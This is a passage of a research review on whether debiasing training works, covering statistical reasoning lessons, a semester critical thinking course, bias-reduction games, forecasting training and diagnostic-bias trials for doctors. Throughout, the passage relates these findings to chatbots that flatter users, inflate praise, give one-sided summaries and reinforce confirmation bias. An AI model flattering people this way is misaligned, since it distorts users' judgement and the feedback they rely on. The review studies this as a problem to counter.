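Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which holds that a larger random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely. In their first experiment, 347 adults and high-school students from suburban New Jersey gave written answers to 18 problems. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer is that a few minutes of play is a tiny sample.

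Some participants first trained for about 25 minutes. One group read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. Another studied three everyday problems with model answers, and a third did both. A fourth read only a one-sentence statement of the rule with a brief example.

| Preparation | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
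|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence statement of the rule | 44% | 58% |
| Three worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation of the rule with gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Explanation and examples | 64% | 71% |

The explanation and the examples each helped, and their combined effect was about the sum of their separate effects. The one-sentence statement, which is the closest of the five to a line on a slide warning that chatbots flatter, made no detectable difference.

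The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as exam results or sports scores. But they improved answers to problems about personal impressions, such as which college a student would like better, as much as answers to problems like the examples. In a second experiment, the researchers divided 166 undergraduates into four groups. One had no training, and the other three had the full training, one with examples about games of chance, one with measurable outcomes and one with personal impressions. The untrained students used a statistical idea in 53% of their answers, and the trained groups did so in 72% to 81%. Trained students did no better on the kind of problem they had practised than on the other two.

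Trained participants knew which rule the experimenters had in mind, and their test booklet told them the rule might help. The results therefore show that people can apply a rule widely when someone has just prompted them to look for it, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

People seem to have more trouble noticing that a statistical rule applies than using it. Across the first experiment, participants used statistical ideas in 75% of their answers about obvious chance but only 33% of those about personal impressions, though they used them about equally well in both. Fong and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked why a second meal at a superb restaurant usually disappoints. Only 5% of undergraduates with no statistics course suggested that the first meal might have been a lucky one. That rose to 50% when the diner in the story chose dishes by dropping a pencil on a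 menu in a language he couldn't read. The students evidently had some grasp of the idea, but most needed an obvious sign of chance to think of it. A chatbot's praise for someone's plan or character belongs with the personal impressions, where people are least likely to think about the quality of the evidence.

The researchers also checked whether training made people complain about small samples indiscriminately. On four of the seven problems where the sample was large enough, trained and untrained people wrongly criticized its size about equally often, and on three of those four hardly anyone did. On the other three problems, about 16% of trained people made this mistake, against 10% of the untrained, but this increase was much smaller than the gain in good answers. On one problem, people who had seen worked examples made the mistake less often than those who had only heard the rule explained,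 probably because one of the examples had a large enough sample.

### A test disguised as a sports survey

The group's best evidence of transfer comes from a telephone survey of 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. The researchers randomly chose half of them to be called in the first week of term and half in the last. The interviewer said she was collecting opinions about sport, and began with real opinion questions, such as what colleges should do about recruiting violations. None of the men voiced any suspicion that the survey was a test.

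The interviewer then asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer would be that a prize-winning season is partly luck, which seldom repeats. In the first week 16% of students gave a statistical answer, and in the last week 37% did. Another question was why the best batting average two weeks into a season is around .450, when no one has ever kept that up for a whole season. The share of statistical answers to that question rose from 50% to 70%.

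The course made no difference on two further questions. One asked whether the better squash player should choose a long or a short tie-break, and the other asked for criticism of a large study of marriage and athletic performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for these two results.

The survey had no comparison group from outside the course, so other things the students learned that term may have contributed. But it tested students without their knowledge, which studies of debiasing training rarely do. After a semester of ordinary statistics teaching, the use of one statistical idea in a conversation about baseball had about doubled, though 63% of the students still explained the rookie's decline without mentioning chance.

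### What remains after two weeks

In the first two experiments, participants took the test straight after the lesson. Fong and Nisbett added a delay in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991). They taught students the rule with examples from one subject, then tested them on that subject or a different one. Students tested immediately did well on both, but for those tested two weeks later, the training helped less with the subject they hadn't practised.

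Training with examples from a single subject may tie the rule to that subject in the learner's memory. Someone who learns about samples only through sport can still recall the rule on any topic while the lesson is fresh. Later, the new problem itself has to remind them of the rule, and a problem about hiring may not do so if they remember only batting averages. Stating the rule in general terms gives learners something to remember apart from the examples, and varying the examples shows them which features of a problem matter.

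This explanation fits the results, but Fong and colleagues did not compare varied examples with narrow ones. Each of their three kinds of problem already included a mixture of examples, and they thought that people trained only on sport might have applied the training only to sport. If the explanation is right, users taught about AI flattery only through examples of chatbots giving in on factual questions would lose the benefit fastest for one-sided summaries and inflated praise.

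Ploger and Wilson (1991) made a more basic criticism of the 1991 study in their comment, *Statistical Reasoning*. They accepted that the training produced a statistically significant improvement, but pointed out that most of the college students still didn't apply it to the problems afterwards. Training can therefore have a real and general effect without changing the usual response.

### A semester of practice in noticing

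Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested a university course that spends most of its time on noticing when a rule applies. It teaches five rules:

- A correlation alone doesn't show that one thing caused another.
- Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean.
- Money, time or effort that is gone for good (a sunk cost) is no reason to carry on.
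- An option is good or bad only in comparison with the best alternative, whose loss is its opportunity cost.
- A run of luck doesn't make the opposite result more likely next time. People who think it does are committing the gambler's fallacy.

Students learn each rule in two stages. The first, commitment, starts with a case so easy that most of them apply the rule without help. The example for opportunity costs is someone who can keep one of three envelopes, opens the first, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the others. The students explain what is wrong with this, put the rule into words and agree to it, often in front of the class. They also learn a slogan, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses".

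The second stage, recognition, lasts for the rest of the semester. The teacher keeps presenting problems in which the rule is harder to see, and mixes problems for different rules so that students can't infer the rule from the week's topic. Whether capital punishment deters crime and whether an exercise routine works both call for the rule about correlation, but students may answer the first from their politics and the second from their own experience at the gym. When a student misses the rule, the teacher brings up the easy case and asks whether the new problem isn't the same. The student then has to reconcile their answer with a rule they have already endorsed.

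The study followed 397 students at one American university, 113 in two critical thinking classes and 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes. At the start and end of the semester, they read short statements of fact and rated how much reason these gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). For the five biases, the right answer was no reason or at most a weak reason. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered a new set of questions.

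| Argument rated | Trained, start | Trained, end | Others, end | Trained, 16 months | Others, 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Ignores regression to the mean | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Counts sunk costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Ignores opportunity costs | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.66 | 1.86 | 2.52 |
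| Sound argument about a cause | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.24 | 3.68 | 4.17 |
| Sound argument for a choice | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.12 | 5.57 | 6.27 |

At the end of the semester, the effect sizes for the first four biases ranged from 0.91 for correlation to 2.01 for sunk costs. Bishop and colleagues put the usual effect of successful debiasing at about 0.5, measured no more than a few weeks later. Answers on the gambler's fallacy barely changed, probably because the question was too easy and most students got it right before the course.

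For the 16-month test they report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 on the same four biases, but those figures come from an analysis of all three tests together, so they partly reflect the students' scores at the end of the semester. Dividing the gap between the two groups at 16 months by the spread of scores within them gives 0.64 for regression to the mean, 0.97 for correlation, 1.32 for sunk costs and 1.52 for opportunity costs. The same calculation for the same 94 students at the end of the semester gives 1.33 to 2.44. The advantage shrank by about two-thirds for regression and hardly at all for opportunity costs, although the change of questions makes this comparison rough. Even the smallest effect at 16 months would be respectable for a course that ended more than a year earlier.

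### Whether the students simply doubted everything

A student who had learned to call every argument weak would have scored very well on the five bias questions. The last two rows of the table, which Bishop and colleagues call scepticism checks, are meant to detect this. They serve the same purpose as the sound outputs in a test of discrimination.

In one check, which closely matched the question about correlation, students rated a sound argument and a flawed one. In both arguments, a country passes a law against crime and its crime rate falls by 3% over two years. The sound one adds that the rate fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. Before the course, the trained students rated the two almost the same, at 4.21 for the sound argument and 4.34 for the flawed one. Afterwards, their ratings were 3.97 and 2.73. The other students still rated the flawed argument slightly higher.

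The second check did the same for opportunity costs. Students rated an argument that the reader should not sign a contract because it would lose $50,000. The argument is weak if every alternative might be worse, but strong if the reader learns that a different contract would make a good profit. The gap between trained students' ratings of the two versions grew from 0.72 points to 3.64. By the end of the semester, the course had therefore mostly taught students to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

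The results after 16 months are less clear. Trained students rated a sound argument for a choice at 5.57 and the others at 6.27, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Bishop and colleagues leave open whether this is excessive doubt or a healthy reluctance to be certain. Trained students also rated the new sound argument about a cause only slightly above the new flawed one (3.68 against 3.39), though the others rated the flawed one much higher than the sound one. Some of the lasting effect may have been general suspicion, but with two questions and so few students it is hard to say how much.

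### How far to trust the result

Only 28 of the 113 trained students answered the 16-month follow-up, about the same proportion as in the other classes. If those who had most enjoyed the course were the ones who replied, the estimate of the lasting effect is too high. The students had also chosen their classes. That can't easily explain why two groups with similar scores in the first week were so far apart in the last, but people who sign up for critical thinking may be more willing to learn it than operators whose employers require a course.

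Each test had only one question per bias, and students answered the same questions at the start and end of the semester. One of the three researchers taught the trained classes, and the team did not register its analysis plan in advance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a separate study of 395 students found the same pattern up to 19 weeks after the course, although it had no scepticism checks.

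The largest doubt is whether what students learned transfers to other settings. Every test used the same format of facts followed by a conclusion, which prompts readers to look for a gap between the two. Someone reading a chatbot's reply under a deadline gets no such prompt. The study included nothing like the Michigan telephone call, and no decisions in which students had something to lose.

It also can't show which part of the course produced the result. Bishop and colleagues favour practice in recognising when a rule applies as the explanation. The earlier finding that people know more rules than they think to use supports this. But the students also had slogans, grades to earn and a public commitment to live up to. A company that copied only the slogans would have little reason to expect the same result.

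### The average over 54 trials

Students in randomised trials have usually improved much less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 such trials with 10,941 participants. The 41 trials that measured how likely students were to commit a bias had a pooled effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

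Even this may overstate the benefit. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. They also found some evidence that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and little evidence on whether the improvement carried over to decisions outside the classroom.

The gap between 0.26 and the effects in the critical thinking course probably has several causes. The course lasted a whole semester, and its teaching and test used the same kind of problem. Students who chose the course may also have had an advantage that random assignment would have removed. An employer planning a short module can expect an effect closer to the pooled figure.

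Teaching methods also made a difference. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, told EducationHQ that the standard university lecture was "almost the worst-case scenario", because students make no judgements and so get no feedback on them. Video games designed to teach about biases were among the most effective methods. Lead author Ghassani Swaryandini says in *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's announcement of the review, that overconfidence is one of the easier biases to shift, since people rarely find out how often they are wrong and can improve once someone tells them.

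A flattering chatbot distorts that kind of feedback. A person who tries out an idea on it gets a quick, specific verdict, as they would in a good course, but the verdict is biased towards what they already thought. Anyone who uses such a chatbot all day may get far more practice in overconfidence than a course can offer in correcting it.

The educational psychologist John Sweller doubts that anyone can teach critical thinking as a general skill. According to EducationHQ, he believes people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. The gumball experiments are evidence against the strongest version of this view, since a short lesson about an urn improved answers about choosing a college. But Sweller's point applies to much of AI flattery. An operator can use a rule to recognize that a summary may be one-sided, but needs to know the subject to identify what the summary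 left out.

### The bias that moved least

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, reading and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Two of the reviewers call it "almost impossible to budge through education" in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the review. Students could understand the idea and still look for information that supported their views. The review's abstract gives a different example of a stubborn bias, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. But training has reduced confirmation bias at least once, among professionals in one European country (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). "Almost impossible" is therefore probably too strong, but confirmation bias is a poor candidate for a quick lesson.

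That is discouraging for training against AI flattery, because a chatbot's agreement directly reinforces this bias. Someone who wants support for an opinion normally has to look for it, and may run into objections on the way. A sycophantic chatbot provides support as soon as the user states the opinion.

Most rules in the critical thinking course forbid something, such as counting a sunk cost or inferring a cause from a correlation. Bishop and colleagues chose them partly because it is easy to see when someone has broken a prohibition. "Don't treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence that you are right" is the same type of rule, and students might well learn it in the same two stages. Overcoming confirmation bias also requires people to come up with the case against their own view. The most similar rule in the course was the one about opportunity costs, which students retained better than any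 other. It asked them only to notice that an argument had left out an alternative, whereas an operator would also have to work out what the alternative was.

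## One-session debiasing games, videos and forecasting lessons

Few employers can give staff a semester-long course in critical thinking, so it matters what an hour or two of training can do. US intelligence agencies paid for much of the research on such short training. A presidential commission had found that analysts who were sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction tended to discount evidence that it had none, and the agencies wanted to reduce such mistakes. The researchers they funded made computer games, videos and short lessons in probability, and followed some of the trainees for months.

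### Four levels of training and an early disappointment

Most of these lessons combine Baruch Fischhoff's four strategies: simply warning people about a bias, telling them its direction, giving them some feedback, and coaching them at length.

In *Debiasing*, Fischhoff (1982) mainly reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easier to predict than it was. According to Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, three of the strategies he reviewed achieved very little, and even intensive personal feedback brought only moderate improvements. They thought this was still true 25 years later.

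In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to teach people to give accurate probabilities, so that things they called 70% likely would turn out true about 70% of the time. Trainees completed 11 sessions, each with 200 judgements followed by detailed feedback. They learned a good deal, almost all of it from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result, which suggests that training can be short but that its benefits may not transfer far.

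By the end of the century, the same pessimism appeared in the intelligence agencies' own textbooks. A book on analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence compares biases to optical illusions, which still fool people who know about them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in a 2018 interview, quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, that training might teach people to reason carefully when something reminds them to, but "the world doesn't provide cues".

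### A game that catches players being biased

The computer game *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* uses all four strategies in about an hour. The player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbour entangled in a fraud at a pharmaceutical company. In each of the game's three levels, the player makes decisions on limited evidence. Eight of these decisions tempt the player into confirmation bias. Others invite the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better.

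At the end of each level, the game stops for a review. Experts define the biases and describe real cases, including the Iraq analysts. Players rate how biased they think they were, then see how biased their decisions actually were. This comparison is meant to counter the bias blind spot, because players who rated themselves as objective see evidence that they weren't. Players also do practice problems with immediate feedback before moving on.

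The practice on confirmation bias mostly teaches players to choose a good test. In one problem, a cook replaces three of the usual ingredients in a cake, using honey for one of them, and the cake turns out well. The player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to take out the honey and leave everything else the same, whereas many people would keep the honey and change something else. In another problem, players learn to test whether someone is an extravert by asking questions that would reveal an introvert.

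Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared this game with a 30-minute video about the same three biases. The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested ways to avoid it, but viewers made no decisions and got no feedback. A second experiment used a sequel to the game and another video, this time about three different biases:

- Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information one considers.
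- Projection is assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself.
- Representativeness is judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

In each experiment, about 240 people in Pittsburgh took a test of their biases, played the game or watched the video, and took a similar test straight afterwards. About four-fifths took a third test online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, the game cut overall bias by 46% straight after training and 35% at the follow-up, while the video cut it by 19% and 20%. In the second, the game cut it by 32% and then 24%, and the video by 26% and then 19%. The table gives the effect size for each bias.

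| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 8 or 12 weeks | Video, at once | Video, 8 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

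These effect sizes compare the same people before and after training, so they can't be compared with the average of 0.26 from the classroom trials, which mostly reflects differences between trained and untrained students. They can still be used to compare the game with the video. At first, the game reduced confirmation bias, the bias a flattering chatbot reinforces most directly, much more than the video did. After eight weeks, the game's effect had almost halved but was still about twice the video's.

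The video taught people more about bias than the game did. On a quiz about recognising biases and telling them apart, viewers' scores rose from about 35 out of 100 to 69, and players' from about 36 to 59. But it was the players whose own answers became less biased. An employer who chose between the two lessons by quiz scores would have picked the one that was less effective at reducing bias.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred, using six kinds of question about confirmation bias, of which the game taught only three. After eight weeks, players had kept more of their improvement on the untaught kinds (0.65) than on the taught ones (0.24). This result is encouraging but rather odd, and it shows only near transfer, from one multiple-choice question to another. A later paper on the game also lists one of the supposedly untaught puzzles, a well-known card problem,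 among those the game teaches.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a trial of five such games that checked for this by showing some people an unrelated video. Those people also became less biased over the next eight weeks, but not by as much as people who had played the games, so practice at the test probably explains only part of the effect.

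Korteling and colleagues also consider the anchoring questionnaire too unreliable for its results to be meaningful. The other scales were more reliable, and independent analysts checked the results for the agency that funded the work. Still, four of the six researchers had helped make the first game. Other teams' games have mostly reduced bias as well, but their advantage over cheaper lessons varies. In the trial of five games, four beat a video on the same biases after eight weeks. In a second experiment with the best three, none did after twelve weeks. Another team found its game no better than a slideshow.

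### An unannounced decision about a race

A questionnaire about bias reminds people to watch for it, so none of these results answers Kahneman's objection. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is the best-known attempt to answer it. Students at HEC Paris, a business school, could sign up for a free session of *Missing*, which the school described as a way to improve their managerial decisions. Before or after that session, they also had to solve a business case in a regular class. The case wasn't on the syllabus, different staff ran it, and nobody told the students it was connected to the game.

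In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large and certain cost. Racing pays well unless the engine fails, and the story encourages the student to race. The case includes two graphs, one of past engine failures at different temperatures and one of past races without a failure. The first graph alone seems to show no clear pattern. The student must compare the two graphs, which have different scales, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold weather on race day. The original case was based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

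Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had already played the game and 108 had not. Racing, the worse choice, attracted 58.8% of the trained students and 72.2% of the untrained ones. The difference is

72.2% − 58.8% = 13.4 percentage points

and as a share of the untrained rate it is

13.4 / 72.2 = 18.6%

Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to make the worse choice. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported 29%, which many readers will still come across, but its corrected abstract says 19%. The absolute gap was 13.4 percentage points, or roughly one extra good decision for every seven or eight people trained, and most trained students still chose to race. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students for whom the training had transferred.

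The students chose their own sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and those whose session fell before the case counted as trained. Keener or more careful students may have picked earlier sessions. The trained group did score higher on a short test of whether people think twice about an obvious answer, which could be an effect of the game or a sign that the groups already differed. The training effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that score, grades and several other differences. But they had not registered their analysis plan in advance, and the main result (p = 0.022) isn't strong enough for us to ignore that.

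The best evidence that the game had an effect comes from comparing students who played it just before the case with students who played it just after. Nobody knew the case was coming, so which group a student ended up in was largely chance. Among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, 48.0% of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who hadn't. This difference makes it more likely that the game affected their decisions.

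It also raises a doubt about how long the effect lasted. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between trained students who had played up to 11 days before the case and those who had played 43 to 52 days before. But subtracting one set of published figures from another separates the students who played in the last three days from the rest.

| When the student played the game | Students | Chose to race |
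|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days before the case | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% |
| Not before the case | 108 | 72% |

Much of the effect seems to come from students who had played the game that week. Those who had played earlier were about nine percentage points less likely to race than untrained students, but in a group this size that gap could be due to chance. The difference between the first row and the next two could also be due to chance. Even so, the study is weak evidence that one session changes decisions a month or two later, especially since the students in the third row took the case after all the game sessions had finished, when there were few untrained classmates left to compare them with.

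Another problem is that the better choice was also the cautious one. If the game had simply made students more nervous, more of them would have withdrawn, which would have looked like better judgement. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect remained after they adjusted for confidence. But confidence in a decision isn't the same as willingness to take a risk, and the students never saw a version of the case in which racing was right.

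The students' written reasons don't settle the question. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 vs. 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 vs. 1.08). They also made no more use of the temperature, which the right answer depended on. The game seems to have made them less inclined to argue for what they already favoured, but not much better at finding the evidence against it. If training had the same effect on chatbot users, they might add fewer arguments of their own to the chatbot's, but they would still miss what it had left out.

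### Professional risk analysts

Business students may differ from people whose job is to weigh evidence, so Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested a similar lesson on 71 analysts preparing a European government's assessment of national risks, such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. The 71 were more than half of the analysts who do this work in that country. The comparison group was 118 master's students on risk-related courses.

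The training took about 40 minutes. It began with a 15-minute lecture on biases, and then the participants worked together through the racing case, which had been the test in Paris. Everyone answered a set of questions before the training and a similar set afterwards, in the same session. Some questions were about national risks and others about everyday matters.

Confirmation bias fell about as much among analysts as among students, and it fell on both kinds of question. The analysts were less biased before the training, even outside their own field, which the researchers had not expected. Going by the published test statistics, the improvement was about 0.35 on the before-and-after scale used for the games, close to the video's immediate effect on confirmation bias (0.38). The analysts still showed plenty of bias after the training, with average scores never below 0.35 on a scale from 0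 to 1, where 1 means a biased answer to every question.

The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a lucky result. But they had no untrained group, so they couldn't separate the effect of the lesson from that of answering similar questions twice in an afternoon. Only 56 of the analysts gave usable answers both times, partly because some had to leave for other work. The study is good evidence that experienced staff don't resist this kind of training or find it useless, but it can't show whether the training changed how any of them assessed floods the next month.

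How biased people thought they were also had no relation to how biased their answers were, so an employer can't find out who needs the training by asking them. Their blind spot shrank slightly after the lesson, but those whose blind spot shrank most were no more likely to have improved on confirmation bias.

### How rarely anyone has tested transfer

Korteling and colleagues searched for every study of debiasing that tested either retention after at least two weeks or transfer to realistic situations. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 tested retention. Only one, the racing study, also tested transfer.

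The count of 52 makes researchers look slightly more negligent than they were, because 29 of those articles were not proper debiasing studies. Excluding them leaves 12 out of 23. The reviewers also set a demanding standard for transfer, which required researchers to measure real behaviour outside the training setting without the trainees knowing. They excluded studies of better reasoning in general, including the two-week follow-up on the law of large numbers, and their search may have missed other studies that used different terms.

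Even so, the studies are few and narrow. Eleven of the 12 articles tested games or videos, most of them aimed at the same six biases that the intelligence agencies had chosen. None followed people for more than 12 weeks. Korteling and colleagues want follow-ups of at least a year. Bishop and colleagues have since done that for a whole university course, but nobody seems to have tried it for a single session.

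The reviewers also question what the players in Paris had learned. *Missing* mostly teaches one technique, looking for a result that would prove an idea wrong. People could learn to use it only on problems that look like tests of an idea, and still favour their own side when they read the news or remember an argument. The technique would be useful against AI flattery, because a user can ask a chatbot for the strongest objection to a plan as easily as for its merits. But they would have to think of asking just after the chatbot has told them the plan is good.

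### Forecasts scored against real events

The most convincing results for a short lesson come from forecasting, a different kind of task. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence agencies ran tournaments in which university teams competed to predict world events. Each year the forecasters got 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile before a certain date, and answered with probabilities they could revise until the question closed. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training used by one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

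The lesson took less than an hour. It taught forecasters to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome occurred in it. It also covered how far to adjust for new evidence, when to average several estimates, and which biases to watch for. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to the lesson or to no training.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on one of two outcomes, which then occurs. The score is

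(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast gets a Brier score of 0, an even split between the two outcomes gets 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome gets 2. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who had only learned to doubt everything would drift towards 50% and score badly on questions with fairly clear answers. The Brier score is therefore a much better check against general suspicion than the racing case, where the only right answer was the cautious one.

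Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones in each of the four years, by 6% to 11%. The published averages imply effect sizes, relative to the spread between individual forecasters, of about 0.5 and 0.6 in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two. These gains correspond to rather small changes in a forecast. Someone who gives the right outcome a 60% chance scores 0.32, and would have scored 10% better by giving it about 62%. An intelligence agency or insurer that makes thousands of forecasts would still find that gain worth an hour of training.

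The advantage also lasted. Chang and colleagues tracked accuracy daily and found the trained group ahead at both the beginning and the end of each nine-month tournament. No trial of the debiasing games followed people for that long.

The forecasters were unusual, however. They were volunteers, mostly men, and about two-thirds had done some postgraduate study. Many spent several hours a week on the tournament. The analysis includes only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so it provides little evidence about people who lost interest. Many forecasters also took part in more than one year, so the four results aren't fully independent. People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, and in the first year the lesson seems to have worked partly by getting people to revise more often.

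The tournament also gave forecasters the cues that Kahneman said the world lacks. Every question asked for a probability, and the forecasters knew that events would show how accurate their answers were. In the last year, trained forecasters had a list of the lesson's principles beside the box where they explained their reasoning. The study shows that an hour's training can improve judgement for months when people keep getting cues to use it, but it didn't test whether they would use the same skills on a question that nobody had framed as a forecast.

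When forecasters ticked the principles they had used, those who cited a comparison class tended to be more accurate, while the lesson's material on politics made no visible difference. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so they may have used comparison classes on easier questions. But this part of the lesson would also be useful to someone whose chatbot has just praised their restaurant plan. They can look up how many new restaurants in the area closed within three years, a number that doesn't depend on the chatbot's praise.

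## Teaching doctors about their own biases

Doctors resemble AI operators more closely than students or volunteer forecasters do. They are skilled, often short of time, and responsible for accepting or rejecting an answer that could hurt someone. For more than twenty years, some medical teachers have tried to reduce wrong diagnoses by teaching doctors to recognise their own biases by name. Trials of this approach have mostly been disappointing, while teaching doctors about the diseases themselves has worked better.

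### Rules that make a doctor stop

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry is the best-known advocate of teaching doctors about bias. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Croskerry argued that most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments stem from errors of thinking, and that these errors are highly preventable. Croskerry proposed teaching doctors cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules that make them stop where a mistake is predictable and look for an alternative. For example, a doctor who finds a broken bone on an X-ray might have a rule to search for a second injury before moving on.

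Some of these rules apply to almost any patient. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* suggests that doctors ask themselves what the second most likely diagnosis is and which diagnosis they must not miss. Other rules cover one common situation. One such rule is to order the same three tests for every adult with chest pain whose condition is getting worse.

A rule about fractures is appealing because it applies whenever there is a fracture, whether or not the doctor feels biased. It gives doctors the kind of cue that Daniel Kahneman complained is usually missing.

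### A seminar that made no difference

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues ran the first sizeable controlled trial, published as *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014). They followed 191 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada through a four-week rotation in emergency medicine. In the first week, 145 of the students attended a 90-minute seminar, and the other 46 had that time for private study.

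The seminar covered two biases. Search satisficing means stopping the search after finding one problem, and so missing a second. Availability bias means judging a diagnosis likely because examples come easily to mind, which favours common diseases over rare ones. The students learned how to monitor their thinking and what to do when they suspected either bias, then practised on cases and got feedback. The teachers told them that each bias can occur in many settings.

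More than three weeks later, the researchers hid six test cases in the students' 48-question exam. Each case came with an X-ray or a heart tracing (ECG).

- Two cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a broken bone in the hand together with a dislocated fingertip.
- Two looked similar but had only one, to catch students who had learned to search for a second problem everywhere.
- Two had an uncommon diagnosis that was easy to mistake for a common one, such as a lung abscess that resembled pneumonia.

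| What students did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Gave a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the students who looked for a second diagnosis, 54% of the trained and 48% of the untrained found the right one, and this difference was not significant either.

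The first two rows are the most informative, because students in both groups offered a second diagnosis at least as often when there was no second diagnosis to find as when there was. The seminar hadn't made students more suspicious, but neither group could tell the two kinds of case apart, and a rule to look again is of little use to students who can't recognise what they are looking for.

One weakness of the trial is that Sherbino and colleagues didn't assign students at random. The first eight groups to take the rotation got the seminar, and the next three didn't. The trial could also reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it might have missed a smaller benefit. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the lack of a measured benefit, because an earlier pilot study by the same researchers had found no effect even straight after the lesson. They also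 suggest that novices may reason too deliberately for a lesson about snap judgements to help them, in which case experienced doctors might gain more.

Trials with qualified doctors have given that hope little support. Smith and Slack (2015), in *The effect of cognitive debiasing training among family medicine residents*, taught a workshop to residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Afterwards the residents were better at making a plan to counter a bias but no better at recognising when they were at risk of one, and their diagnoses agreed with their supervisors' no more often than before. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned some doctors to use a debiasing exercise while working on misleading cases. The doctors believed it helped, but O'Sullivan and Schofield found no improvement in their accuracy.

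One clear exception is a randomised trial by Jenkins on diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. The cases were designed to provoke particular errors, so the trial shows that such training can work when the likely errors are known in advance, but not how often doctors would meet such cases in a clinic.

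### Experts who could not agree on what they saw

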